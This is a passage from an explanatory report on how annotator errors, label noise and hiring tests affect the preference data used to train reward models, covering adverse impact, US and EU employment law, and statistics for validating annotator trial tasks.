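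Pooling removes scattered errors, such as misreading a date or clicking the wrong button, but fixing errors that annotators share requires better guidelines or different annotators. If a clearer explanation of the house rule raised accuracy on the difficult items from 20% to 60%, the majority of three would be right on 88% of all items instead of 77%. If the difficult items required chemistry, the company would have to select people who knew chemistry.

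A majority vote of a large group can do worse than one person. If annotators are right 95% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 40% on the rest, one annotator gets 84% right, a majority vote of three gets 86%, and that of a very large group gets about 80%. Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018) quotes research by Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos on this kind of mixture, in which most tasks are easy but most of the group gets the few hard ones wrong. *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016), a news report on related work by Galesic, puts the best size at around five to seven people for questions such as who will win an election. Few annotation projects can afford larger groups.

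The rate at which annotators agree doesn't show which kind of error they make. OpenAI's contractors agreed about 73% of the time. Annotators would agree that often if they were right on 84% of items and their errors were scattered evenly, but also in the first example above, where they are right on only 72%. A company could find out which case applies by having seven people label each item in a set with carefully checked answers. The majority would be right on about 98% of the items if errors were scattered evenly, and on 80% in the first example.

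Repeated judgments by the same person give a rough idea of how much of the error is random. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who saw a comparison again chose the same response 68% of the time, in 75 comparisons. People would agree with themselves at that rate if they had a usual answer to each item and departed from it at random in one judgment out of five. Pooling judgments should average out much of this random error, but it can't correct a usual answer that is wrong.

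Shared errors can also arise after hiring. If three annotators paste the same item into the same chatbot, their three answers amount to one opinion. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators who work under the same conditions and see the same material may shift their judgments in the same direction. The reward model would then learn the shift as if it were a real preference, and collecting more data wouldn't reliably remove it. The argument is plausible, but its evidence comes from other kinds of machine learning rather than an experiment on annotators.

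Software can also introduce errors that a vote among annotators won't correct. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found the bug only by manual inspection, months after the data came out, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

Annotators may not notice such faults themselves. Wu had 50 people compare chatbot responses and then explain their choices. On some items, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One person rejected a response about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised it after the swap as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

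### How much wrong labels harm a reward model

A wrong label matters less if the reward model can learn the right pattern from the other labels. Wu tested this by reversing 0 to 50% of the labels in a public Anthropic dataset and training two small reward models on the results. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points.

The average gap between the model's scores for the better and worse responses shrank much faster. It halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for the model with 86 million parameters, and at 33% for the one with 2 billion. Wu treats this as a serious loss that ordinary accuracy checks miss.

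Some shrinkage is harmless, however. In the usual reward model, a two-point lead means that 88% of annotators should prefer the higher-scoring response. If 16% of the labels are reversed at random, only 76% of the recorded choices will favor it, equivalent to a lead of about 1.15 points. A reward model that learned perfectly from those labels would show a much smaller lead but still rank the responses correctly.

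Wu's experiment with concentrated errors is more worrying. He reversed the same share of labels, 30%, either on the pairs with the clearest difference or on the closest pairs. The model kept most of its ability to distinguish responses when the errors were on the clear pairs, but lost almost all of it when they were on the close pairs. Reversing the close pairs flipped the smaller model's preferences on 40% of pairs, nearly as many as reversing half of all labels at random. Reversing every close pair is a shared error, because it consistently trains the model to prefer the wrong response.

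Wu also used the damaged models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half its labels reversed did no better than picking at random, yet the scores it gave its choices kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. A developer who relied on those scores would have thought the system was improving.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) likewise found that reward models tolerate a good deal of random labeling error. The researchers replaced some labels with random ones and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons.

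| Share of labels replaced at random | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

About half of the random labels would have been right by chance, so replacing 50% of the labels with random ones is closer to reversing 25% of them. Accuracy fell most on reasoning questions and difficult conversations, so developers have more reason to pay for good labels there. The researchers also simulated annotators who used the rating scale differently, so that one person's "much better" was another's "slightly better", and found that this made almost no difference.

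These experiments add errors to labels that already contain some. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) found noise in public datasets whatever the source of the labels. Wu's "clean" labels matched his own participants' choices only 56% of the time. The 0.9-point fall is therefore the effect of adding errors to an imperfect dataset, and removing the existing errors might help by more or less than that.

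Developers can also change how they train the model. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a method that did better than earlier noise-resistant ones, both when errors were random and when they favored shorter responses. But a training method can't make up for knowledge of chemistry that every annotator lacked.

### Three labels on one item or one label on each of three

If reward models can average out scattered errors across items, a company may not need to collect several labels per item. Suppose it can afford 3,000 labels from annotators who are right 72% of the time. It can label 3,000 items once each, or label 1,000 items three times each and keep the majority answer, which will be right 81% of the time.

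As a rough rule in learning theory, a label with accuracy $p$ is worth $(2p-1)^2$ of a perfect label, so a coin flip is worth nothing. A label that is right 72% of the time is worth .19, and the majority vote of three such labels is worth .38. Three single labels on different items are together worth .58, about 50% more than three labels on the same item. Repeating labels helps even less when annotators share errors, because the majority is then more consistently wrong on difficult items.

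This calculation assumes that items are cheap and equally informative, and the relevant experiments come from other tasks. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tried to predict how a full panel of several people would label the emotions expressed in recordings and dialogues. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed number of labels across more items worked better than concentrating them on fewer, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. In each of three datasets, a second extra label on the same item improved predictions only 32 to 38% as much as the first.

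*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) similarly found that search systems ranked results better when trained on many queries with one relevant passage each than on a quarter as many queries with four each. The four passages for each query were different, not one passage labeled repeatedly, so the result supports covering more queries but doesn't test majority voting.

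Repeated labels make more sense for a test set than for training data, because one wrong answer in a small test set can change which model looks best. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images, three experts judged each response or pair that lacked a known answer, and the researchers kept the majority's verdict. The researchers dropped comparisons where the experts split three ways or most called a tie. The experts earned $250 an hour, so three judgments of six minutes each would cost $75, which few companies would pay for every training item.

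A company also needs some overlap between annotators to find those who have misunderstood the guidelines. It could give a tenth of the items to three people and the rest to one, rather than having several people judge every item, as NVIDIA did. It also needs overlap if it wants to know how opinion divides on items where people's values differ.

Label quality can matter more than quantity. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 290,000 carefully curated pairs (1.8% of the project's pool), beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The project differed from earlier ones in several ways, including using AI to help with curation, so human labeling may not account for all of the improvement.

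The source of the labels also matters. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared human preference data with model-generated data at the same cost. The synthetic data gave good results for little money but soon stopped improving. Human data needed more than ten times the budget to match or beat it on helpfulness, and did not match it on summarization at any budget tested. Sources of human data also varied widely in quality. The experiments covered smaller models and one tuning method, but they give a company good reason to test a small batch from each vendor before paying for three labels per item.

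### When a few good judges beat everyone

Once a company has records of its annotators' work, it can choose the best few to vote on each item. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) tested a similar approach on about 31,700 estimates of quantities such as prices and distances, and about 28,000 economic forecasts by professionals. It compared averaging everyone's answers with relying on the best past performer or on a small group of the best. The table shows how much smaller each method's error was than the average judge's.

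| Whose answers count | Everyday estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 37% | 21% |
| The best judge on the latest result | 12% | 15% |
| The best judge on the whole record | 25% | 10% |
| A small group chosen on the latest result | 34% | 26% |
| A small group chosen on the whole record | 42% | 24% |

The figures for small groups are averages over groups of two to ten people. These groups did much better than the single best judge, whose past success was often partly luck. One economist was the most accurate of about 50 in the second half of 2005, but came 34th on growth and 32nd on inflation in the next half-year. However, the small groups did only slightly better than the average of everyone's judgments, and the difference was clearly larger than chance only for economic forecasters chosen on their latest result.

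Errors in numerical estimates can cancel out, since one person may guess too high and another too low. Preference labels are more like votes. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014) studied votes in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, using an online game about English football. Each week, players chose a captain whose points would count double. Copying a random player's choices all season would have earned 212 points. Following the most popular choice would have earned about 280, whether it was taken from all 61,635 players or from as few as 30 random ones.

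Goldstein and colleagues then ranked the players using only their results from earlier seasons. A vote among the top 10,000, or any smaller top group, would have earned more than 300 points. The prediction behind the ranking correlated about .46 with players' total scores, so a moderately valid predictor was enough to select a group that beat the whole crowd. Giving better players more votes, instead of excluding the weaker ones, added little.

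Adding weaker annotators to a good group can make its majority vote less accurate. If three annotators are each right 85% of the time, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. Adding two who are each right 55% of the time lowers this to 89%, even though both are better than chance. Adding two who are each right 75% of the time instead raises it to 95%.

Whether to exclude anyone therefore depends mainly on how much annotators differ. Suppose ten people have each completed a 50-item trial, and their errors are independent. If their true accuracy averages 72% with a standard deviation of 6 points, a vote among the three with the best trial scores would be right about 86% of the time, compared with about 92% for a vote among all ten. If the standard deviation were 15 points, the best three would reach about 95% and beat the full group. In both cases, using three annotators costs less than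 a third as much per item as using ten.

Selecting annotators also works better when the weaker ones share a mistake that the stronger ones avoid, such as missing a faulty reaction mechanism. But a company needs a reliable record of each person's work before it can pick the stronger ones, and 19 audited choices per person would be far too few. Annotators who have judged hundreds of items are easier to rank. The company could also keep the weaker annotators and have them judge the clearer pairs, while its best annotators in each subject judge the close ones, where Wu found that wrong labels do the most damage.

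## Who passes the test and whose preferences the model learns

A stricter pass mark usually raises accuracy, but it can also change which groups of people do the annotation. Psychologists have studied this mainly in the United States, by comparing the average test scores of Black and white people. They express the gap in standard deviations to compare tests with different scales. With a gap of .67 standard deviations, the average person in the lower-scoring group scores higher than about 25% of the higher-scoring group. The groups still overlap enough that a random person from the lower-scoring group would outscore a random person from the higher-scoring group about 32% of the time.

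### Gaps in scores and pass rates

Sackett and colleagues list average score gaps for the main hiring tests, and white people score higher on every test in the table. The last two columns are calculated by assuming that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width and that 30% of white applicants pass.

| Test | Gap in average scores | Black applicants who pass | Ratio of the two pass rates |
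|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability test | .79 | 9% | .31 |
| Work sample | .67 | 12% | .39 |
| Job knowledge test | .54 | 14% | .48 |
| Biographical questionnaire | .33 | 20% | .65 |
| Structured interview | .23 | 23% | .75 |
| Integrity test | .10 | 27% | .89 |

Under a US guideline called the *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below .80 is a sign of *adverse impact*, which means that one group passes at a markedly lower rate than another. Only the integrity test has a ratio of .80 or higher. The figure for job knowledge comes from people who already had jobs. Their employers had probably turned away many low scorers, so the gap among applicants may be larger.

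The ratio also depends on the pass mark. If 80% of white applicants pass a work sample, about 57% of Black applicants will pass, a ratio of .71. If only 2% of white applicants pass, which is close to the acceptance rate Mercor claims, about 0.3% of Black applicants will pass, a ratio of .16.

Many employers have chosen work samples because they believed these tests show little difference between groups. The usual estimate of the gap between Black and white test-takers was .38 standard deviations, but Roth, Bobko and colleagues (2008), in *Work Sample Tests in Personnel Selection*, found that this estimate included tests that weren't work samples and was affected by range restriction. Among job applicants, they found a gap of .73. An employer who used the old estimate and expected 18% of Black applicants to pass would have seen about 10% pass.

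The gap also depends on what the work sample measures. Roth and colleagues found an average gap of .80 for ratings of reasoning and job knowledge, but only .21 to .27 for ratings of social skills. Comparing two chemistry answers depends mostly on reasoning and knowledge, so a trial task of such comparisons will probably have a gap closer to .80. The gap may be smaller when applicants judge whether a reply to a grieving user is tactful. We can infer little from these figures about applicants in most of the 77 countries and regions where NVIDIA's annotators live.

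Unequal access to the jobs in which people learn the skill may be one cause of the average gaps in test scores, since Sackett and colleagues also list a gap of .49 in years of experience. If so, giving applicants practice items before the trial should narrow the score gaps. They also point out that people can improve at work samples and knowledge tests through study and practice, so a company has good reason to let rejected applicants try again with new items.

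### What dropping the reasoning test now costs

Cognitive ability tests have the largest gap between groups. In *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, Berry, Lievens and colleagues concluded that leaving the ability test out generally has little or no effect on validity and substantially reduces adverse impact. They used the lower validity estimates from 2022, whereas psychologists had thought for decades that employers who dropped these tests would make much worse predictions. When Sackett and colleagues compared sets with the same number of tests, average validity was almost identical with and without the ability test.

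An employer who wants a ratio of .80 must still give up some validity, though less than researchers used to think. Berry and colleagues therefore argue that the debate should move on to the other tests. In annotator hiring, that means the trial task, which may have nearly as large a gap as the ability test.

Adding a structured interview to the trial task helps somewhat. If scores on the two correlate .20 and count equally, validity rises from .33 to .48 and the ratio of pass rates from .39 to .45. Counting the interview twice as much as the task keeps validity about the same, at .49, and raises the ratio to .53, which is still far below .80.

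### Why this matters more in annotation

The reward model learns only the preferences of annotators who pass the hiring test, so the test can affect the model as well as the applicants. A garage that hires few Black mechanics may have treated applicants unfairly, but a well-repaired gearbox works the same whoever repaired it.

For example, a user asks a chatbot to check a message written in African American English. One response rewrites the message in standard English, and the other keeps the dialect and corrects a single typing error. Suppose 80% of Black applicants and 45% of white applicants prefer the second response. If 200 of 1,000 applicants are Black and the rest are white, 52% of all applicants prefer it.

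The company then gives everyone a trial task with a gap of .67, and 240 white applicants and 23 Black applicants pass. Black people make up 20% of the applicants but 9% of those who pass, and support for keeping the dialect falls from 52% to 48%. The reward model will learn that people prefer the rewritten message, although nobody changed their mind and every annotator answered honestly. If the two groups had held the same opinion, the test would not have affected this label.

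Outsiders can rarely tell how often this happens because, as Chalkidis found, developers disclose little about how annotators' backgrounds might influence the data. OpenAI, a partial exception, surveyed its InstructGPT contractors. The 19 who replied were mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, and three-quarters were under 35.

### Careless applicants and honest dissenters

A trial task can also exclude people directly for their opinions, whatever group they belong to. Suppose a trial has 50 items and a pass mark of 38. Forty items have factual answers and 10 are about values, such as whether a chatbot should discuss a contested election. The research team has written an answer key for all 50.

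Dana reads everything carefully and gets 80% of the factual items right, but she disagrees with the team about politics and matches its key on only 20% of the value items. Carl shares the team's views and would match the key on 80% of the items if he read everything, but he guesses on 40% of them. Both have an expected score of 34. Dana has about a 10% chance of passing and Carl about 14%, while a careful applicant who shares the team's views has about an 81% chance.

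Rejecting Dana makes some sense if the team wants annotators to reproduce its own judgment, but not if it wants to know what the public thinks. Scoring only the 40 factual items, with a pass mark of 30, raises Dana's chance of passing to 84% and Carl's to only 22%.

### A filter that changed the majority's verdict

Companies can also lose dissenters after hiring, when they remove annotators whose ratings look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues tested such a filter on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful an accurate and helpful answer to a prompt would be.

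Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 subjects, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the classifications on which all three agreed. For each subject on which a person had rated at least five prompts, they divided the variation in that person's ratings by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means that the person rated prompts on the same subject more alike than a random set of prompts.

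Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators at the median ratio. To imitate a small annotation project, they repeatedly drew five people at random and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, treating 50 as the dividing line. They did this with all the annotators, with the more consistent half, and with the less consistent half.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Across all annotators, the inconsistency ratio correlated at −.65 with the average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

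That percentage may overstate the effect of the filter. In the paper's appendix, 17 of the 150 PluriHarms verdicts (about 11%) changed when only the consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the inconsistent half did. The percentage probably adds the two, which together make about 19%. If so, the filter itself changed about 11% of verdicts, which is still a lot for a step that many teams would regard as routine cleaning.

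The filter may have mostly removed noise. Someone who picks numbers at random on this scale will average about 50. If careful annotators averaged 63, random clickers would look 13 points more permissive without having permissive views. Some of the ratings are also hard to defend as opinions. One person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, but only 6 to a request for a more graphic version. Another gave 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for the same way of sabotaging a nuclear reactor. When two prompts meant the same thing, about 17% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

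But the filter may instead have changed whose opinions counted. It compares ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same one, so it can penalize people who distinguish between prompts on the same topic. Suppose two annotators rate five prompts about hacking, ranging from a vague question to a request for working malware, and five harmless prompts about cooking. The strict annotator gives all the hacking prompts 100 and the cooking prompts 0, for an inconsistency ratio of 0 on hacking. The permissive annotator gives 100 to the two worst hacking prompts and 0 to everything else, for a ratio of about 1.7. Both follow a clear rule and might each repeat their own ratings exactly next week, but the filter would keep the strict annotator and remove the permissive one.

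The average gap of 13 points fits either explanation, but the individual ratings could help distinguish between the two. Random clicking would pull ratings toward the middle, so the inconsistent group would rate harmful prompts too low and harmless prompts too high. Permissive views would lower the ratings of doubtful prompts without raising those of harmless ones.

Demographics barely predict inconsistency, so a company could have removed half of the annotators for inconsistency, seen much the same demographic mix, and still ended up with a stricter chatbot. The subject of the prompts accounted for about half of the variation in the inconsistency ratio, and lasting differences between annotators accounted for only about a tenth. A team with inconsistent ratings should first check which subjects produce them and whether its guidelines cover those subjects. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open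 whether filtering out inconsistent annotators improves the reward model.

### Keeping skill and values apart

The most useful change is to set the pass mark on factual items only, as in Dana's case, and to check attention on value items by repeating some of them. The permissive annotator in the hacking example passes this check because she gives the same rating both times. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, and calculate that repeating 5% of the items adds 5% to the cost.

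Factual scoring protects dissenters, but it doesn't close the gap between groups, because factual items test the reasoning and knowledge on which average scores differ most. A company could therefore use two sets of annotators, with a strict test for those who judge chemistry or medical answers and a basic test of reading and attention for those who judge contested questions. If the basic test passed 95% of the larger group, it would pass about 84% of the smaller one, assuming a gap of .67 standard deviations. In the dialect example, the share of Black annotators would fall only from 20% to 18%.

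Another option is to recruit the second set to match the population, as pollsters do. PRISM, the other dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed, includes groups of participants recruited to match the British and American censuses. Matching on age, sex and ethnicity doesn't guarantee a match on opinions, as the inconsistency filter shows. For political questions, recruiting directly by political views may work better. Federal employment law doesn't protect private-sector workers from discrimination over their political views, though some states and cities do.

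A company that can't change whom it recruits can weight the labels it gets. In the dialect example, counting each Black annotator's vote 2.3 times and each white annotator's vote 0.88 times restores the original 20% share and brings support for keeping the dialect back to 52%. Weighting works only if the people who passed think like the members of their group who failed, which is doubtful if the test favors people with more education. The smaller group also has only 23 people, so a few unusual opinions could have a large effect.

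### United States law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. According to the law firm Ogletree, the law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* is intentional, such as rejecting someone because she is Black. *Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral practice, such as a test, disadvantages one group more than others, and it can be unlawful even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. An employer can defend such a test by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.

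The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, contain the four-fifths rule and explain how to make this defense. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, they require an employer whose test has adverse impact to carry out a formal validation study.

Federal agencies are now abandoning this approach. An April 2025 executive order directed them to give disparate impact as little priority as possible, according to Proskauer's *EEOC Withdraws Longstanding Guidance On Criminal History In Employment* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, later told its staff to stop work on complaints based only on unintentional discrimination, according to Legal 500's *EEOC Rescinds Long-Standing Guidance On Use Of Arrest And Conviction Records* (2026).

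In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared the EEOC's reading of the law, including the Uniform Guidelines, unconstitutional. The office would presume that common tests such as aptitude tests are job-related. People who sue would have to prove that the test caused the difference between groups and identify an equally effective alternative with less impact. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the federal agencies reply that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

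On 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of its Uniform Guidelines. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the agency planned to finish in November, and the change would take effect in January 2027. Employers' current obligations generally remain until then. A separate, earlier-stage proposal would end the duty to keep validation records and data on applicants' race and sex.

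None of these steps repeals the ban on disparate impact, which is in Title VII itself. Rejected applicants can still sue (Duane Morris, *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote*, 2026), and courts don't have to accept the Justice Department's opinion. The experts consulted for Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advise employers to keep measuring adverse impact and validating their tests. An annotation company needs most of the data for this anyway to find out whether its trial task works.

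Trying to correct an imbalance has become riskier. Title VII has banned different pass marks for different racial groups since 1991. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) reports that the EEOC rescinded its guidelines on affirmative action in June 2026, so employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on them in good faith. The agency's enforcement plan to 2029 also targets job advertisements that encourage specific groups to apply, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Eliminates Decades-Old Affirmative Action Guidelines*. A company may therefore attract less federal attention for a test that few Black applicants pass than for a quota meant to offset the test's effect.

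Many annotators are independent contractors, and Title VII generally protects only employees and people applying to become employees. To decide whether someone is an employee, courts look at how much control the company has over the work. A company that sets an annotator's hours and closely supervises her work could be her employer even if it calls her a contractor.

Another federal law, Section 1981, bans intentional racial discrimination in contracts, including contracts with freelancers, but it doesn't cover disparate impact. These federal laws therefore give a genuine contractor little protection against a test that their group fails more often. A contractor whom a company rejects to fill a racial quota may have a strong case, however. OpenAI didn't name the law that kept it from choosing InstructGPT's contractors by demographic, but Section 1981 would explain the restriction for race.

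### European Union law

European Union law goes further in both respects. Its 2000 directive on racial equality covers access to self-employment as well as to jobs, and it bans indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact. A company may use a test that puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage only if the test is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

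The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, under a heading that also includes access to self-employment. Suppliers of these systems must check their training data for bias and document how the systems work. Companies that use the systems must tell candidates they are doing so and assign trained people to oversee the systems. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

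An automated interviewer like the one Katya met would very likely count as high-risk under the EU AI Act if a company used it to choose annotators in the EU. A program that only counts how many of an applicant's choices match a fixed key probably wouldn't qualify as AI under the Act, but the ban on indirect discrimination would still apply to the test.

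## Checking the test against later labels

To learn how well its trial task works, a company has to run a validation study that compares applicants' scores with the quality of the labels they later produce. Klie and colleagues list qualification tests among the recommended practices for annotation projects, but found that few researchers had measured how much such practices improve the data.

### Admitting some people who failed

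During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces tested how well their selection tests worked by sending 1,143 men to pilot training regardless of their scores, according to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP). Normally, 42% of these men would have been turned away. Men with higher scores were more likely to finish the training and had fewer accidents. Among about 1,000 men in the experiment, 35% of those who had passed the initial screening exam graduated, compared with 11% of those who had failed it. The Army could measure this difference only because it also trained the men who had failed.

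An annotation team can do something similar on a smaller scale. Suppose 500 people take a 50-item trial and 150 pass. The company keeps everyone's answers, admits the 150, and also admits 70 of the other 350 by lottery. A manager shouldn't choose the 70, because she would pick people who seemed promising for other reasons. Nobody who trains, supervises or audits the annotators should know who failed.

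Admitting these people should lower accuracy only modestly. With the earlier figures for applicants' accuracy and a trial validity of .33, those who failed will be right on about 71% of items, compared with about 74% for those who passed. With a validity of .69, the figures are 70% and 77%. To limit the effect of errors, the company can have someone else relabel the 70 people's items, or give everyone in the study lower-stakes work. It shouldn't give easier work only to the people who failed, since that would hide the difference it wants to measure.

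All annotators should get the same mix of work, including the same 100 audit items hidden among the ordinary ones in the first week and another 100 in the third month. Judges who had no part in writing the trial key label these items without seeing any annotator's choices. Using the same items for everyone also saves money, because five judges make 500 judgments for each audit whether the company has 50 annotators or 500.

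The third-month audit should be spread over several weeks. Sackett and colleagues report that supermarket cashiers' speed in one week correlated .80 on average with their speed in another, while a four-week average had a reliability of .95. Accuracy on difficult comparisons probably varies more from week to week than scanning speed does.

In *Problems and Techniques*, a volume on the Air Forces' research methods, Thorndike (1947) evaluates criteria by their relevance, reliability and freedom from bias. An audit of later labels is relevant only if its items come from the live work.

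The team then correlates trial scores with audit scores. Each of the 70 people admitted by lottery represents five applicants who failed, so each counts five times in the calculation. Because of this weighting, the 220 people the company followed give a result only about as precise as 132 applicants chosen at random would.

If the correlation is high in the first week and low in the third month, the trial may measure skill but not lasting effort, weaker annotators may have caught up, or the guidelines may have changed. The team should recalculate the first-week correlation using only people who stayed for three months, to check whether the drop is due to who left. The correlation will also vary somewhat by chance. With 100 people, the 95% confidence interval is .16 to .51 for a correlation of .35, and −.10 to .29 for a correlation of .10.

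### Testing current annotators

A faster approach is to give the trial to current annotators and compare their scores with audits the company already has.

| Design | Time needed | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit those who pass and a random share of those who fail | Three months | Whether people below the pass mark would have done worse | Puts some weaker annotators to work |
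| Follow only those who pass | Three months | Whether high passers do better than low passers | Has no information about people who failed |
| Test current annotators | A few days | Whether the trial matches existing differences in quality | Current annotators differ from applicants |

Current annotators have already learned the house rules. They also have less reason than applicants to use a chatbot on the trial, and perhaps less reason to try hard. A trial that correlates .40 with audits among current annotators could therefore predict audits much less accurately among applicants, especially if many of them cheat.

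Testing current annotators is still a good first step. If the trial can't distinguish people with long records of good work from those with long records of poor work, the company should fix it before spending three months on a larger study. A weak result is weaker evidence against the trial if the company hired these annotators using an earlier version of it, because that would have restricted the range of scores.

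### How many people a study needs

The number of people needed depends on how strong the correlation is. The table shows how many people the study needs for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation at the usual 5% threshold.

| True correlation between trial and audit scores | People needed |
|---|---|
| .50 | 29 |
| .30 | 85 |
| .20 | 194 |
| .10 | 783 |

The sample of 85 includes only annotators who complete the audit, so a company that expects a quarter of its annotators to leave within three months should start with about 113.

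A team the size of OpenAI's, with about 40 contractors, can learn very little from one study. If it finds a correlation of .20, the 95% interval runs from about −.12 to .48, so the trial could be useless or better than most hiring tests. Klie and colleagues found that dataset creators had the same problem when they estimated how many of their labels were wrong, because their samples were often too small to support a conclusion.

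A longer audit reduces the number of people the study needs. Suppose true accuracy in the trial and true accuracy on the job correlate at .48, as they would if a 50-item trial had a validity of .33. With 100 audit items per person, chance errors in the audit lower the expected correlation to about .26, and the study needs about 110 people. With 25 items per person, they lower it to about .18, and the study needs about 230.

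A small team can also combine its own result with earlier research, an approach Sackett and colleagues mention. The average validity of work samples in ordinary jobs is .33, with a standard deviation of .09 between settings. Suppose 40 annotators produce a correlation of .20, which rises to .25 after correction for errors in the audit. Weighting each figure by its precision gives a combined estimate of about .32, barely different from the earlier average. If the team doubts that annotation resembles ordinary jobs and doubles the standard deviation to .18, the estimate falls to .29.

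SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* gives professional guidance on what counts as adequate evidence. The American Psychological Association approved the fifth edition in 2018 as an official statement on employee selection testing. For a study like this one, the guidance calls for a relevant, reliable and uncontaminated measure of performance, a sample that represents the applicants, and enough people to detect the expected correlation. It also accepts other evidence, such as a documented match between the content of the test and the content of the job. A team with 40 annotators can document this match by recording how it sampled the trial items from live work and who checked the answer key. This supports using the trial but doesn't show how accurately the trial predicts later work.

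### Correcting for the people who never got in

Many companies will refuse to admit anyone who failed the trial. They can still estimate the trial's validity among all applicants if they admitted people based only on trial scores.

Suppose a company admits the top 30%. As Sackett and colleagues show, the standard deviation of these people's trial scores will be about .52 of the standard deviation among all applicants. The correction uses the ratio of the larger to the smaller, $U = 1/.52 = 1.92$, and the correlation $r$ among those admitted:

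$$R = \frac{rU}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2U^2}}$$

If $r$ is .20, the top of the fraction is .385 and the bottom is 1.053, which gives an estimated correlation of .37 among all applicants.

The Air Forces' results show the effect. Among 1,650 men already selected by earlier tests, scores on one form of the screening exam correlated .26 with success in pilot training. In the experiment that admitted men regardless of their scores, the correlation for the same form was .40.

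The correction doesn't make a small study more informative. With 40 people, the interval of −.12 to .48 becomes roughly −.23 to .73. A company should therefore report both the original and corrected correlations, and correct the ends of the interval as well as the estimate.

If the company also corrects for errors in the audit, it should do so before correcting for range restriction, because it measured the audit's reliability among the people it admitted. With a reliability of .64, the correlation rises from .20 to .25 (.20 divided by the square root of .64), and correcting for range restriction raises it to about .45. Underestimating the audit's reliability would make this figure too high, so Sackett and colleagues suggest averaging equally credible reliability estimates instead of choosing the lowest.

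Psychologists disagree about how often such corrections are appropriate, but this one is clearly unjustified in several situations. For example, if the company admitted the top 30% on an equal mix of the trial and an unrelated interview, the standard deviation of trial scores would fall only to about .80 of its original size, so using .52 would exaggerate the trial's validity. Formulas for mixed selection exist, but they require more information, such as how the trial and the interview are related.

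A company that has everyone's scores should calculate both standard deviations directly instead of inferring the .52 from its hiring rate. If it admitted some people by lottery and weighted them properly in the study, it shouldn't apply the correction, because the calculation already includes low scorers.

The formula also assumes that accuracy rises steadily across the whole range of trial scores. But a trial might screen out careless applicants without distinguishing among careful ones. The correlation among people who passed would then be zero, and so would the corrected figure, even though the trial was useful. Researchers can detect this only by admitting some people who failed.

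### Whether a reasoning test adds anything

A company may wonder whether to add a reasoning test to its trial task. To find out, it gives both to the same applicants and fits an equation that predicts audit scores from the two together:

$$\text{audit score} = a + b_1(\text{trial}) + b_2(\text{reasoning})$$

The reasoning test improves on predictions from the trial alone if $b_2$ is clearly above zero, meaning that among people with equal trial scores, those with higher reasoning scores tend to do better work. Psychologists call this improvement *incremental validity*.

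Suppose the trial correlates .35 with audit scores, the reasoning test correlates .25 with them, and the two tests correlate .40 with each other. The best combination then correlates .37 with audit scores, a gain of only .02 over the trial alone. Detecting that gain with 80% power would take about 470 people. If the two tests correlated only .10, the combination would reach .41, and about 140 people would be enough to detect the gain.

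A test can be valid on its own and still add nothing to a set of other predictors. Situational judgment tests receive a weight of −.13 in Sackett and colleagues' best combination of six predictors, because the other five already cover what is useful in them.

When scores are restricted, the trial's advantage over the reasoning test can look smaller than it is. In the first example, if the company admitted only the top 30% on the trial, the trial's correlation with audit scores would fall from .35 to .19, and the reasoning test's from .25 to .16. The two would look almost equally good, and someone might replace the trial with the cheaper test.

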